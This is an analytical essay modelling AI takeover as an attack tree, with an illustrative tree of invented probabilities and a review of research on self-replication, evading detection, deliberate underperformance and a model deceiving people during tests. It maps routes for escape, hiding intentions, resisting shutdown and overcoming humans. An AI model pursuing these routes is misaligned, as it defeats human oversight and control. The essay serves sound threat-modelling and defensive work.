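# AI takeover as an attack tree: required stages, alternative routes and how their odds combine

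## What is an attack tree, and what does one for AI takeover look like?

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into subgoals, and those into smaller subgoals, down to single steps. Security engineers draw attack trees for safes, e-mail programs, voting systems and power grids. The same method works for AI takeover, in which a misaligned AI gains lasting control over human affairs and humans cannot reverse this. An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with those of the people who built it.

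People who argue about AI takeover often disagree about the structure of the problem before they disagree about any number. Some picture a long chain of difficult steps, any of which could go wrong for the AI, while others picture an intelligent attacker with many options who needs only one to work. An attack tree can represent both, and whoever draws one has to specify which steps are all required and which are alternatives.

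### Schneier's safe

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (*Dr. Dobb's Journal*, 1999) explains the method with a physical safe. The goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the tree and is called the root. Below it are four ways a thief could achieve that goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or deliberately install the safe improperly so that it opens easily later. The thief could learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner through bribery, threats or eavesdropping. A step that the tree does not break down further is called a leaf.

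Most of the nodes in this tree are OR-nodes, which the attacker reaches if any one of their children succeeds. Eavesdropping is an AND-node, which the attacker reaches only if all of its children succeed, because the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. A child of an OR-node is a route, one of several ways to the same subgoal, so extra routes help the attacker. A child of an AND-node is a stage that the plan requires, so extra stages help the defender.

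To assess a particular safe, Schneier gives each leaf of the tree a value and works upward. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR-node is possible if at least one child is possible, and an AND-node is possible only if every child is. In his illustrative example, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

Costs carry more information. An OR-node takes the cost of its cheapest child, since the thief needs to pay for only one route. An AND-node takes the sum of its children's costs, since he must pay for every stage. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for 20,000 dollars. Suppose the defender pays that person better, so that a bribe would cost 80,000 dollars. The cheapest attack then costs 60,000 dollars, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten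 someone. The bribe has become 60,000 dollars more expensive, but the thief's cheapest option has risen by only 40,000 because he can switch routes. He can't switch at an AND-node, so raising the cost of one stage raises the cost of the whole subgoal by the same amount.

These values mean little until the analyst has decided who is attacking. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) describes adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and considers countermeasures only against attacks that fit the adversary's means and objectives. Schneier similarly contrasts terrorists, who may be willing to die, with bored graduate students, who usually stop short of bribery and blackmail. The values on a takeover tree likewise apply to one AI system at one time, with particular skills and access. A more capable system would need new values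 even if the tree's structure stayed the same.

Schneier's other example better shows the purpose of an attack tree. People worried a good deal about whether keys for PGP, an e-mail encryption program, should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. In a tree whose root is "read a message encrypted with PGP", breaking the key is one of many routes, and a hard one. It is much easier to record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the copy of PGP on the victim's disk. A longer key protects only against a route that a sensible attacker would have ignored anyway. People who debate AI takeover by considering only one vivid scenario, such as an army of robots, can likewise overlook easier routes.

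### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which reliability engineers use to trace an accident back to its possible causes. Fault trees began at Bell Laboratories, in work on American ballistic missiles. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, date them to 1961, while Rausand (2005) puts their first use in 1962, in the safety analysis of the launch control system for the Minuteman missile. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back that it discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry took up such methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

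In the 1990s, analysts extended these trees from accidents to deliberate attacks. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces this change to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991, with a worked example of seizing administrator privileges on a Unix computer. A book by Amoroso followed in 1994, and in 1998 a paper by Salter and colleagues was the first to use the name "attack tree". Schneier co-wrote that paper, and later writers often credit him alone. The 2013 paper counted more than thirty related methods.

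In their basic form, fault trees and attack trees are the same mathematical object, as Budde and colleagues show with a wooden gate. The gate can collapse because its planks rot or its hinges rust. A burglar can also break it by cracking the planks or dislodging the hinges, and the diagram is the same. The trees differ in how the events at their leaves come about. Faults happen by chance, so the hinges are no more likely to rust because the planks are sound, but a burglar can inspect the gate and choose to attack its weakest part.

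Because of that difference, fault-tree engineers usually want the total chance that the system fails by any path, while attack-tree analysts more often want the single best attack, since an attacker may pick the most promising option. The two groups can therefore attach different probabilities to the same OR-node. They also work with different evidence. Engineers can estimate how long a machine part lasts before it fails, but Budde and colleagues consider the probabilities of basic attack steps very hard to know. Takeover is an extreme case because there are no past takeovers to count.

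Kumar and Stoelinga's "attack-fault trees" combine accidental failures with deliberate attacks. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates them with a drone that crashes into a person. A damaged rotor can cause the crash, and so can an attacker who floods the drone's communications until messages get lost. A full takeover tree would probably need both kinds of leaf, since a monitoring system can be down because the AI sabotaged it or because somebody forgot to switch it on. The theory of these combined trees is still underdeveloped. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveyed fourteen methods for analysing accidents and attacks together. None had introduced a new way to represent how the two interact, even in the textbook case of a locked door that keeps burglars out and traps people in a fire.

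### Minimal attacks and blocking sets

The rules for "possible" and "impossible" amount to a small piece of logic, and writing it out makes the rest easier to follow. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, start from a set $A$, which contains the leaves that the attacker has carried out. The structure function $f(v, A)$ equals 1 if those leaves are enough to reach node $v$, and 0 if they are not:

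- If $v$ is a leaf, $f(v, A) = 1$ exactly when $v$ belongs to $A$.
- If $v$ is an OR-node, $f(v, A) = 1$ exactly when $f(u, A) = 1$ for at least one child $u$ of $v$.
- If $v$ is an AND-node, $f(v, A) = 1$ exactly when $f(u, A) = 1$ for every child $u$ of $v$.

The function's value at the root, written $f(A)$ for short, indicates whether the whole attack succeeds. The stages under a plain AND-node can be completed in any order, while a variant called the sequential AND requires a specific order.

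Their example is a thief who wants somebody's PIN. He can steal the notebook that contains it ($n$), or he can both intercept transactions ($t$) and exploit weak encryption ($p$). In symbols, the root is $n \lor (t \land p)$, where $\lor$ stands for OR and $\land$ for AND. Three sets of leaves succeed: $\{n\}$, $\{t, p\}$ and $\{n, t, p\}$. The last includes unnecessary steps, since he could skip either the notebook theft or the other two steps and still get the PIN.

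A minimal attack is a smallest set of leaves that together reach the root. "Smallest" here means that no leaf is superfluous, and it does not mean that the set has the fewest leaves of all. Both $\{n\}$ and $\{t, p\}$ are minimal, though one has twice as many steps as the other. Each minimal attack is a complete plan with nothing spare in it, and an attacker succeeds exactly when he has carried out every step of at least one of them. Any tree, however many layers it has, therefore flattens into an OR over its minimal attacks:

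$$f(A) = \bigvee_{M} \; \bigwedge_{a \in M} [a \in A]$$

where $M$ runs over the minimal attacks and the bracket equals 1 if the attacker has carried out leaf $a$ and 0 otherwise. For big trees the list can get out of hand, because the number of minimal attacks can grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

This flattening relies on what Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call coherence, meaning that an additional step never turns a successful attack into a failed one. That seems a harmless assumption for a thief with a notebook, but it is a substantial one for an AI. An AI that both steals and rents computing power has a backup if it loses one supply, but it also leaves a second trail for investigators. In a plain attack tree, an analyst can account for this only by giving a less favourable value to the leaf for evading detection.

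The defender can use the same tree to find blocking sets, which are minimal sets of leaves whose failure stops every attack. The PIN code has two, $\{n, t\}$ and $\{n, p\}$, so the defender has to protect the notebook and also spoil either half of the attack on the encryption. To find blocking sets, the defender swaps every AND for an OR and every OR for an AND, and reads "fails" wherever the original has "succeeds". This works because an AND-node fails as soon as one stage fails, while an OR-node fails only when all its routes do. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the resulting diagram a success tree. The defender can check the result by confirming that every blocking set shares at least one leaf with every minimal attack, since otherwise that attack could still succeed.

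Fault-tree engineers call a minimal attack a "minimal cut set" and a blocking set a "minimal path set". The cut is through the system the engineers want to keep running, which fails when every event in a cut set happens. In a takeover tree, that system is human control over human affairs, so a cut set is enough for the attacker to succeed. Many readers expect the reverse, that a cut set is what the defender must cut. Stamatelatos and colleagues offer "minimal failure set" and "minimal prevention set" as more descriptive names.

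### A small tree for AI takeover

Building a tree starts with the root, and Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get the root wrong "a surprising number of times". They recommend stating the criteria for the root before drawing anything below it. For takeover, the criteria are that an AI system has control, that the control lasts, and that humans cannot reverse it. An AI that shuts down a country's power grid for a week and then loses its foothold does not meet them, and neither does a group of people who seize a government with the help of an obedient AI. These harms belong in separate trees, because Schneier advises giving each goal its own tree, even if the trees share branches.

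The analyst works down from the root in small steps, starting with immediate causes. In the handbook's example, no water comes out of a tap because either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst settles which it is before looking further up the pipe for causes such as a valve closed by the water company. For AI takeover, the analyst first asks what must be in place immediately before an AI has irreversible control, and leaves the details of hacking or robotics for lower in the tree.

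The example tree has four stages below the root. The AI needs computing hardware that its developer cannot simply switch off. It has to avoid discovery and shutdown while it prepares. It must keep itself supplied with electricity, replacement hardware and labour, whether human or robotic. And it has to overcome the people who oppose it. Whether all four are really necessary is open to dispute, and the example tree simply stipulates that they are. In outline form, which Schneier also prefers once a tree becomes complicated, it looks like this:

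```
Takeover (AND)
|
+-- C: get compute outside the developer's reach (OR)
|      +-- c1: steal it                       0.3
|      +-- c2: buy or rent it                 0.4
|
+-- E: evade detection and shutdown           0.3
|
+-- I: sustain power, hardware and labour     0.4
|
+-- R: overcome human opposition (OR)
       +-- r1: cyber attack                   0.2
       +-- r2: persuasion and politics        0.2
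       +-- r3: physical force                 0.1
```

Each number stands for the chance that the AI succeeds at that step if it tries. All seven numbers are invented for illustration. They come from no data and no expert, and they are not a forecast. How such numbers combine depends on whether success at one step changes the odds at another. The logic of the tree needs no numbers at all:

$$\text{Takeover} = (c_1 \lor c_2) \land E \land I \land (r_1 \lor r_2 \lor r_3)$$

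E and I are both stages and leaves, because the example tree does not break them down further. Fault-tree engineers use a diamond to mark an event they leave undeveloped, either because it matters little or because they lack the information to develop it. Lack of information is the better justification here. Evading detection could mean hiding from the developer's monitoring or disabling it, and sustaining a supply of hardware is an enormous task with parts of its own.

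The tree is also simpler than a realistic one because every leaf has exactly one parent. In a realistic tree, skill at persuasion might be a leaf with two parents, since it could help an AI both rent computing power under a false identity and win political allies. Most writers still call such a diagram a tree, but the simple method of working upward from the leaves can then give wrong answers for some kinds of value, including probabilities.

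Every minimal attack on the example tree takes one route from C, one route from R, and both E and I. Two routes times three routes gives six minimal attacks, each with four leaves:

| | r1: cyber attack | r2: persuasion and politics | r3: physical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1: steal compute | {c1, E, I, r1} | {c1, E, I, r2} | {c1, E, I, r3} |
| c2: buy or rent compute | {c2, E, I, r1} | {c2, E, I, r2} | {c2, E, I, r3} |

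Seven leaves can form 128 different sets, counting the empty one. Twenty-one of those sets reach the root, and each contains at least one of the six sets in the table. The number of leaves in a set is a poor guide to whether it succeeds. An AI that manages only four leaves, c2, E, I and r2, takes over. An AI that can steal and rent compute, escape detection, and beat its opponents by hacking, politics or force has six of the seven leaves, but it still fails if it cannot keep the power on.

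Swapping AND and OR in the tree gives the blocking sets. Takeover fails if any one of C, E, I or R fails. C fails only if the AI can neither steal compute nor buy or rent it, and R fails only if all three ways of overcoming opposition fail. That gives four blocking sets: {E}, {I}, {c1, c2} and {r1, r2, r3}. Defenders who reliably catch the AI in time block every route by making one leaf fail, while those who stop the theft of compute, the cyber attack and the political campaign still leave {c2, E, I, r3} open. Whether E is the best place to spend money depends on what it costs to make each leaf fail. A blocking set may also have only one leaf because the analyst did not divide that leaf further. If the tree split E into two alternative routes, hiding from the monitors and disabling them, {E} would become a set of two, and the defenders would have to stop both.

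## Which parts of a takeover are required, and which have substitutes?

Whether a real takeover would need all four stages of the example tree is a factual question. We can test whether a stage is required by looking for a plausible story in which an AI gains irreversible control without it. One such story is enough to show that the stage is only one of several routes.

People who claim that a stage is required can usually keep the claim true by describing the stage more loosely. For instance, an AI does not have to break into a data centre, but it does have to run on some computer. The looser claim is harder to deny but less useful, because defenders can't tell from it what to guard. Many disagreements about what a takeover requires are partly about how loosely to describe the requirement.

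### What published breakdowns treat as necessary

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an unusually explicit breakdown, a fault tree that they call ASI-PATH. It concerns an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it is superintelligent, a process known as takeoff. The resulting system gains what Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe to follow:

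```
ASI catastrophe (AND)
|
+-- An ASI gains decisive strategic advantage (AND)
|      +-- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
|      +-- people create a seed AI (OR)
|      |      +-- an AI of novel design
|      |      +-- an emulation of a whole human brain
|      |      +-- some other kind
|      +-- containment fails
|
+-- The ASI acts unsafely (AND)
       +-- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
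       +-- the AI does not make its own goals safe
       +-- nothing deters the ASI
```

Preventing any one of the six conditions prevents this kind of catastrophe. The alternatives are lower in the tree and can have their own requirements. For example, emulating a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Several branches end in a box labelled "other", for possibilities that nobody has identified yet. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities to any of these conditions or alternatives.

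It is easy to confuse AND with OR, as Barrett and Baum do in their account of containment. Developers might limit takeoff, so that the AI never becomes superintelligent, or they might contain a superintelligence that already exists. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either safeguard fails, but then explain this as meaning that the AI takes off and nobody contains it, which requires both safeguards to fail. The explanation fits their scenario better, because if the AI never becomes superintelligent, there is no superintelligence to contain. The distinction determines whether a defender needs only one safeguard to work or both.

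Elsewhere they left a gate undecided because they could not tell whether safe goals require measures both before and during takeoff, or whether either would be enough. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested calculating the tree each way, perhaps with a probability for each version. More takeover trees could do this, because uncertainty about a gate can matter more than uncertainty about any number beneath it.

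ASI-PATH and the example tree also have different roots. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe. A superintelligence that permanently took charge and treated people well would therefore count as a takeover in the example tree but not as a catastrophe in ASI-PATH. The example tree starts later, with a misaligned AI that already exists and is trying to take over, so all four of its stages fit inside ASI-PATH's single box for containment failure.

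Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, starts from what he calls the classic takeover. An AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, improves itself explosively, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers influence and resources, and then strikes. In an attack tree, this is a long series of steps joined by AND, which must happen in a fixed order. He summarises the core of Bostrom's argument in two steps, that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Critics object that such stories contain many specific details, each of which could turn out to be false. Sotala agrees that this is a problem for any single story, but answers that most of the details have alternatives.

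He groups his alternatives under several headings, which are like stages, and a scenario takes one option, or route, from each. An AI might become powerful through its own takeoff, the collective progress of many AIs, a few crucial capabilities such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, or a gradual transfer of power from humans. It might become autonomous by escaping, by being released, or by staying officially confined but effectively in control. There might be one AI or several. Unlike ASI-PATH, his account does not require superintelligence, because an AI that is "dumb" in most respects could still have the particular abilities that a takeover needs.

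A large population of AIs can also substitute for superintelligence. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argues that AIs with roughly human skills would threaten civilisation if they sought to disempower humanity and their population were comparable to ours or larger. On this account, a takeover needs a great deal of computing power to run all those copies, but it doesn't need any single AI that outclasses every human.

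Two other breakdowns cover only the early part of a takeover. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, define "autonomous replication and adaptation" as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new obstacles. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a threat called "rogue replication", which Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Both definitions join their parts with AND, but neither includes overcoming human opposition, so an AI could satisfy either and still be no more than a persistent nuisance.

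Barrett and Baum, Sotala and METR therefore all require that human control over the AI fails at some point. They agree much less on how control fails and what the AI must then do, so the example tree's four stages need testing on those two points.

### Must the AI leave its developer's hardware?

The case for escape is that a developer can switch off its own machines. An AI that runs only in one company's data centres depends on that company not noticing or not objecting. Once copies exist elsewhere, as Air and colleagues point out, the defenders have to disable every one of them, since a single surviving copy can start again.

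But an AI doesn't have to break out if someone releases it. Sotala lists several possible motives, including commercial pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation, as when the person releasing it is close to death. He also describes an AI that stays confined and works as a company's strategic adviser. Officially it only makes suggestions, but the company follows them because the AI has always been right and no employee wants to risk their job by going against its advice.

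An AI might also stay hidden inside the company that developed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of such a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness that agents could achieve to increase substantially in the coming months.

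This is an expert judgement about what was plausible, and METR did not catch a rogue deployment in progress. The companies could also withhold information or silently withdraw before the exercise ended. Still, it is some evidence that an inside route exists. The difficulty METR identifies is keeping a rogue deployment going once defenders respond.

An AI also has a practical reason to stay on its developer's computers, since large models run best on many closely connected chips and developers own unusually large numbers of them. An AI that flees to rented servers or hacked office computers may have to run slowly, in fewer copies, or as a smaller and less capable model. How much it loses depends on how efficient future AI becomes. Escape makes little sense if a highly capable system needs a large cluster, but if it can run on a single chip, it could hide on a large share of the world's computers.

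So stage C of the example tree is required only if it is defined loosely, as having hardware that the AI's developer can't or won't switch off. The two routes beneath C, stealing compute and buying or renting it, leave out keeping the hardware the AI already uses. Adding that as a third route would raise the number of minimal attacks from six to nine, and blocking {c1, c2} would no longer be enough to prevent a takeover. Defenders would have to monitor their own data centres as well as lock down outside ones.

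### How well can AI systems copy themselves?

Researchers have tested the outside routes more thoroughly than any other part of the tree. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, breaks self-replication into parts such as obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Its tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, passed more than half the time on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, where a pass meant success in at least one of ten attempts. That standard is generous if a failed attempt would alert somebody.

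The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of those 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tasks are simplified and a model outside the tests would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

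RepliBench scores the parts separately, so a high score does not show that a model can do them one after another. Air and colleagues, at the safety organisation Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence. They placed an AI agent on one machine and instructed it to break into a second, which ran a deliberately vulnerable web application. The agent then had to install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests.

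| Model | Released | Successes in runs without a refusal | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
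| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The researchers report rates that exclude refusals, which is the right choice for a takeover tree because a misaligned AI would presumably not refuse to carry out its own plan. The rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Smaller models that anyone can download are also gaining this ability. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single graphics card, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs.

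In a further demonstration, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it after the third copy.

These results are weaker evidence about escape than they may seem. Each target had one easy weakness and no defences. The Claude and GPT models also copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which they could not access. To escape, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, which the experiment did not test. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft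 jelly" and expects much weaker results against a company with even moderate monitoring. He argues that sending 100 gigabytes of weights across a company network for every new copy would be very conspicuous.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter standard by also requiring copies to persist and to work in different computing environments. It found significant obstacles, including the models' difficulty in keeping track of context and in making decisions across several agents. As in the institute's results, getting onto a machine was easier for the models than staying there. The tests predate Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may do better.

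Whether models would try to replicate is a separate question from whether they can. The UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put agents in charge of a realistic cluster of servers, with jobs such as balancing the load or keeping a service alive. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models attempted to copy themselves under operational pressure, but making another copy was a sensible way to do the assigned job. The result shows that an AI can come to replicate without any wish to escape, and it is weak evidence that one would do so against its developer's wishes.

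### Must the AI hide?

Stage E in the example tree requires the AI to evade detection and shutdown. Secrecy seems essential for an AI that is still weaker than the people who could stop it. If it reveals its aims early, they can delete it, retrain it or cut its access, and they will watch the next system more closely. In the usual story, the AI therefore behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

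Yet discovery harms an AI only if somebody acts on it. Sotala describes a gradual takeover that needs no secrecy. Companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more functions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so. People know this is risky, but by the time the systems make all the important decisions, too much depends on them to turn back. A company that switched off its AI on its own would lose business to competitors, and a country that did so might be unable to run its hospitals.

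An AI could also survive discovery because its opponents can't reach all its copies, or because it acts faster than they can agree on a response. Some AIs might even attempt a takeover without a reliable hiding place, though they would probably fail. If two systems could each take over given enough time to prepare, each risks losing to the other while it waits. Sotala argues that either might therefore move early, even with a slim chance of success.

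Defenders of the secrecy requirement can fairly reply that these substitutes take time to acquire. An AI has to spread widely before it is too widespread to remove, and people have to depend on it before it is too disruptive to switch off. Until then, the people with the authority to shut it down must see no reason to. In the gradual story, they may know what the AI does every day but not what it is aiming for. The AI therefore doesn't need to hide its actions, but it would find it harder to succeed without hiding its intentions, at least while it is weak.

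Evidence about that kind of concealment is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to, and that methods for detecting this worked less well as tasks became harder or models larger. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no models reasoning openly about underperforming on their own initiative, though in a few cases models noticed the test and behaved differently. Such a search cannot find a model that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning, which is the case that matters most for a takeover.

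E still requires that nobody stops the AI before its control becomes irreversible. Hiding is one way to achieve this, but an AI might hide only at first and later make itself indispensable. Besides improving detection, defenders therefore need to keep the ability to switch the AI off once they detect it, which means keeping backup systems, trained staff and the legal authority to act.

### Must the AI run its own power and chip supply?

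Some people regard logistics as the main bottleneck in a takeover. An AI needs chips, the chips need electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and crews. Replacing worn-out chips requires one of the world's most intricate supply chains. An AI that killed or scattered the human workforce would lose the people who keep its power and chip supplies running. The electricity grid might fail within days or weeks, and the AI could then run only as long as its backup generators did.

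If this is right, an AI that wants lasting control must automate a large part of the economy before it openly turns on humanity. That would take years of building robots, factories and mines, much of it in plain view. Only a technology that eliminated long supply chains could shorten the process. The usual candidate is advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom from local materials. Inventing it might itself require a long programme of experiments. The logistics argument therefore also supports ordinary safety measures, because monitoring and restrictions would have years to work.

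One reply is that an AI could survive on what humanity leaves behind. Suppose everyone vanished, leaving one AI as capable as an exceptional human, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it could control. The robots would collect more chips and panels from empty houses, each new chip would run another copy of the AI, and the copies would build more robots. Solar panels last for decades, and chips can too if treated carefully, so the copies would be in no hurry to make new chips. When they did, they could use slow, simple methods that no human company would find profitable.

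This thought experiment works if a powerful AI can run on very little hardware and its robots can repair one another. The first AI systems that might attempt a takeover may not meet either condition. If such a system needs a large data centre, a rooftop solar panel can't power it, and it would have to start rebuilding before its equipment decays with most of its intelligence switched off. The disagreement is partly about how efficient AI will be, and later systems will have a better chance of being efficient enough than early ones.

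A better reply is that humans can keep doing the work. Power-station crews don't need to know who they ultimately work for, or they may know and keep coming to work because they need the wages or fear the alternative. Stalin, for example, relied on other people to mine coal. An AI that controlled a government or several large companies could use their supply chains just as the previous management did, and automate them later. *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test tried, unprompted, to deceive real people into carrying out a step for it. That is very far from running an economy, but it is also an attempt to substitute human work for the AI's own.

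If an AI depends on human workers, however, they have some power over it, because the people who run the grid could refuse to. Takeover as defined here must be irreversible, so those workers must remain unable to coordinate a refusal, unwilling to face the consequences, or unaware that there is anything to refuse. Dictators have kept control in these ways for decades, though some have been overthrown. An AI that never aged and could watch every worker would have some advantages they lacked. Whether its control would last is therefore a political question that an engineer's estimate of how long a transformer lasts can't settle.

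Stage I remains a required stage, because the example tree already allows the labour to be human or robotic, and an AI needs electricity whoever supplies it. If the AI keeps the workforce in place through persuasion or coercion, though, the same skill contributes to both I and R, so the two stages share a leaf. Robots take time to build and human workers have to stay obedient, so an AI that relies on either has to avoid being stopped for longer.

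Replication tests provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could maintain the infrastructure it depends on. RepliBench's tasks end with a copy persisting on someone else's computer, while other people pay for repairs and supply the electricity. A model could score 100% on every task without showing that it could keep a power station running.

### Must the AI overcome anyone?

Overcoming human opposition is almost part of the definition of takeover, since control that humans could reverse would not count. An AI can avoid stage R only if no serious opposition forms. In the gradual takeover that Sotala describes, people give up control a little at a time in return for things they want, and they may never decide to resist. The AI uses no cyber attack or physical force, and may not run a political campaign either, so a tree that lists only those three routes would miss this one.

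The routes under R are otherwise good examples of substitutes, since an AI that is bad at robotics might be good at politics. Sotala adds biological warfare, which would go under physical force in the example tree or need its own leaf. Karnofsky's argument adds another kind of substitution, because a large population of AIs with ordinary skills could use several of these routes at once.

Current evidence covers skills that these routes rely on, which is far from testing the stage itself. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models were better at shifting people's political attitudes in conversation. But when it compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who used ordinary internet search, both groups' beliefs became more accurate by almost exactly the same amount. Measuring how a chat changes someone's survey answers is useful, but it doesn't show whether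 an AI could hold together a coalition that governs a country against its rivals' wishes.

### The stages with the best claim to be unavoidable

R is the most clearly required as a matter of logic, but it is the least informative for a defender because it mostly restates the goal. Among the stages with real content, I has the strongest case for being required. Every lasting takeover needs electricity, working hardware and somebody or something to maintain them, and the known ways round that requirement only change who does the maintenance. The part of E that concerns shutdown ranks next, because no AI can take lasting control if people stop it first, though secrecy is only one of several ways to prevent them. C as drawn has the weakest case, since an AI might rule from its developer's own data centre, with the developer's consent or without the developer's knowledge.

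Defenders have measured these stages in almost the opposite order. Self-replication, which belongs mainly to C, has benchmarks, repeated trials and a published trend. I, the stage an AI would find hardest to avoid, has only a debate among well-informed people about solar panels and power stations. Some developers have become less worried about replication on its own. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the capability thresholds for one of its stricter safeguard levels, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

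The strong case for treating stage I as required also depends on the choice of root. An AI that wants to rule has to keep the power on, but one that only wants to do damage, or does not mind being destroyed along with everyone else, has no such need. In Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs", defenders contain the systems after catastrophic damage. None of the AIs takes over, and none needs a supply of spare parts to do that damage. If the root were "an AI kills ten million people", stage I would disappear from the tree, and a defender who had relied on logistics to stop every attack would have no protection against this one.

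## How do the odds combine when each step is independent?

If the leaves are independent, their probabilities determine the probability of the root once an analyst has decided which steps are required stages and which are alternative routes. Two steps are independent if success or failure at one doesn't change the odds at the other. The steps of a real takeover would surely affect one another, but assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple and gives a baseline for comparison with more realistic assumptions.

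### The two rules

At an AND-node the AI needs every child to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. At an OR-node the AI fails only if every child fails, so the analyst multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. For children with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$P(\text{AND}) = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n$$

$$P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \cdots (1 - p_n)$$

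In the example tree, whose numbers are all invented, the AI can steal compute (0.3) or buy or rent it (0.4). Both routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so C succeeds with probability 0.58. Simply adding 0.3 and 0.4 would give 0.7, which is too high because it counts the cases where both routes work twice. The three ways of overcoming human opposition all fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576, which leaves 0.424 for R. The root is an AND-node, so:

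$$P(\text{Takeover}) = 0.58 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.424 \approx 0.030$$

On these illustrative numbers, an AI that attempts a takeover has about a 3.0% chance of success. Its chance at each stage is at least 30%, but it has to get through all four.

The OR rule favors the AI because it assumes that the AI can try every route, and that a failed theft of compute doesn't spoil a later attempt to rent some. An AI that has to commit to one route at each OR-node would do best to buy or rent compute and then rely on either cyber attack or persuasion. Its chance, again using invented numbers, is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 1.0%, which is roughly a third of its chance when it can try every route.

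The gap between the total chance and the best single attack depends on how good the attacker's other routes are. In the PIN example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the thief's best single attack is to steal the notebook, which succeeds with probability 0.07. His other route requires him to both intercept transactions (probability 0.95) and exploit the weak encryption (0.01), so it succeeds just under 1% of the time. Trying both routes therefore raises his chance only from 7% to 7.9%.

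### When one leaf feeds two branches

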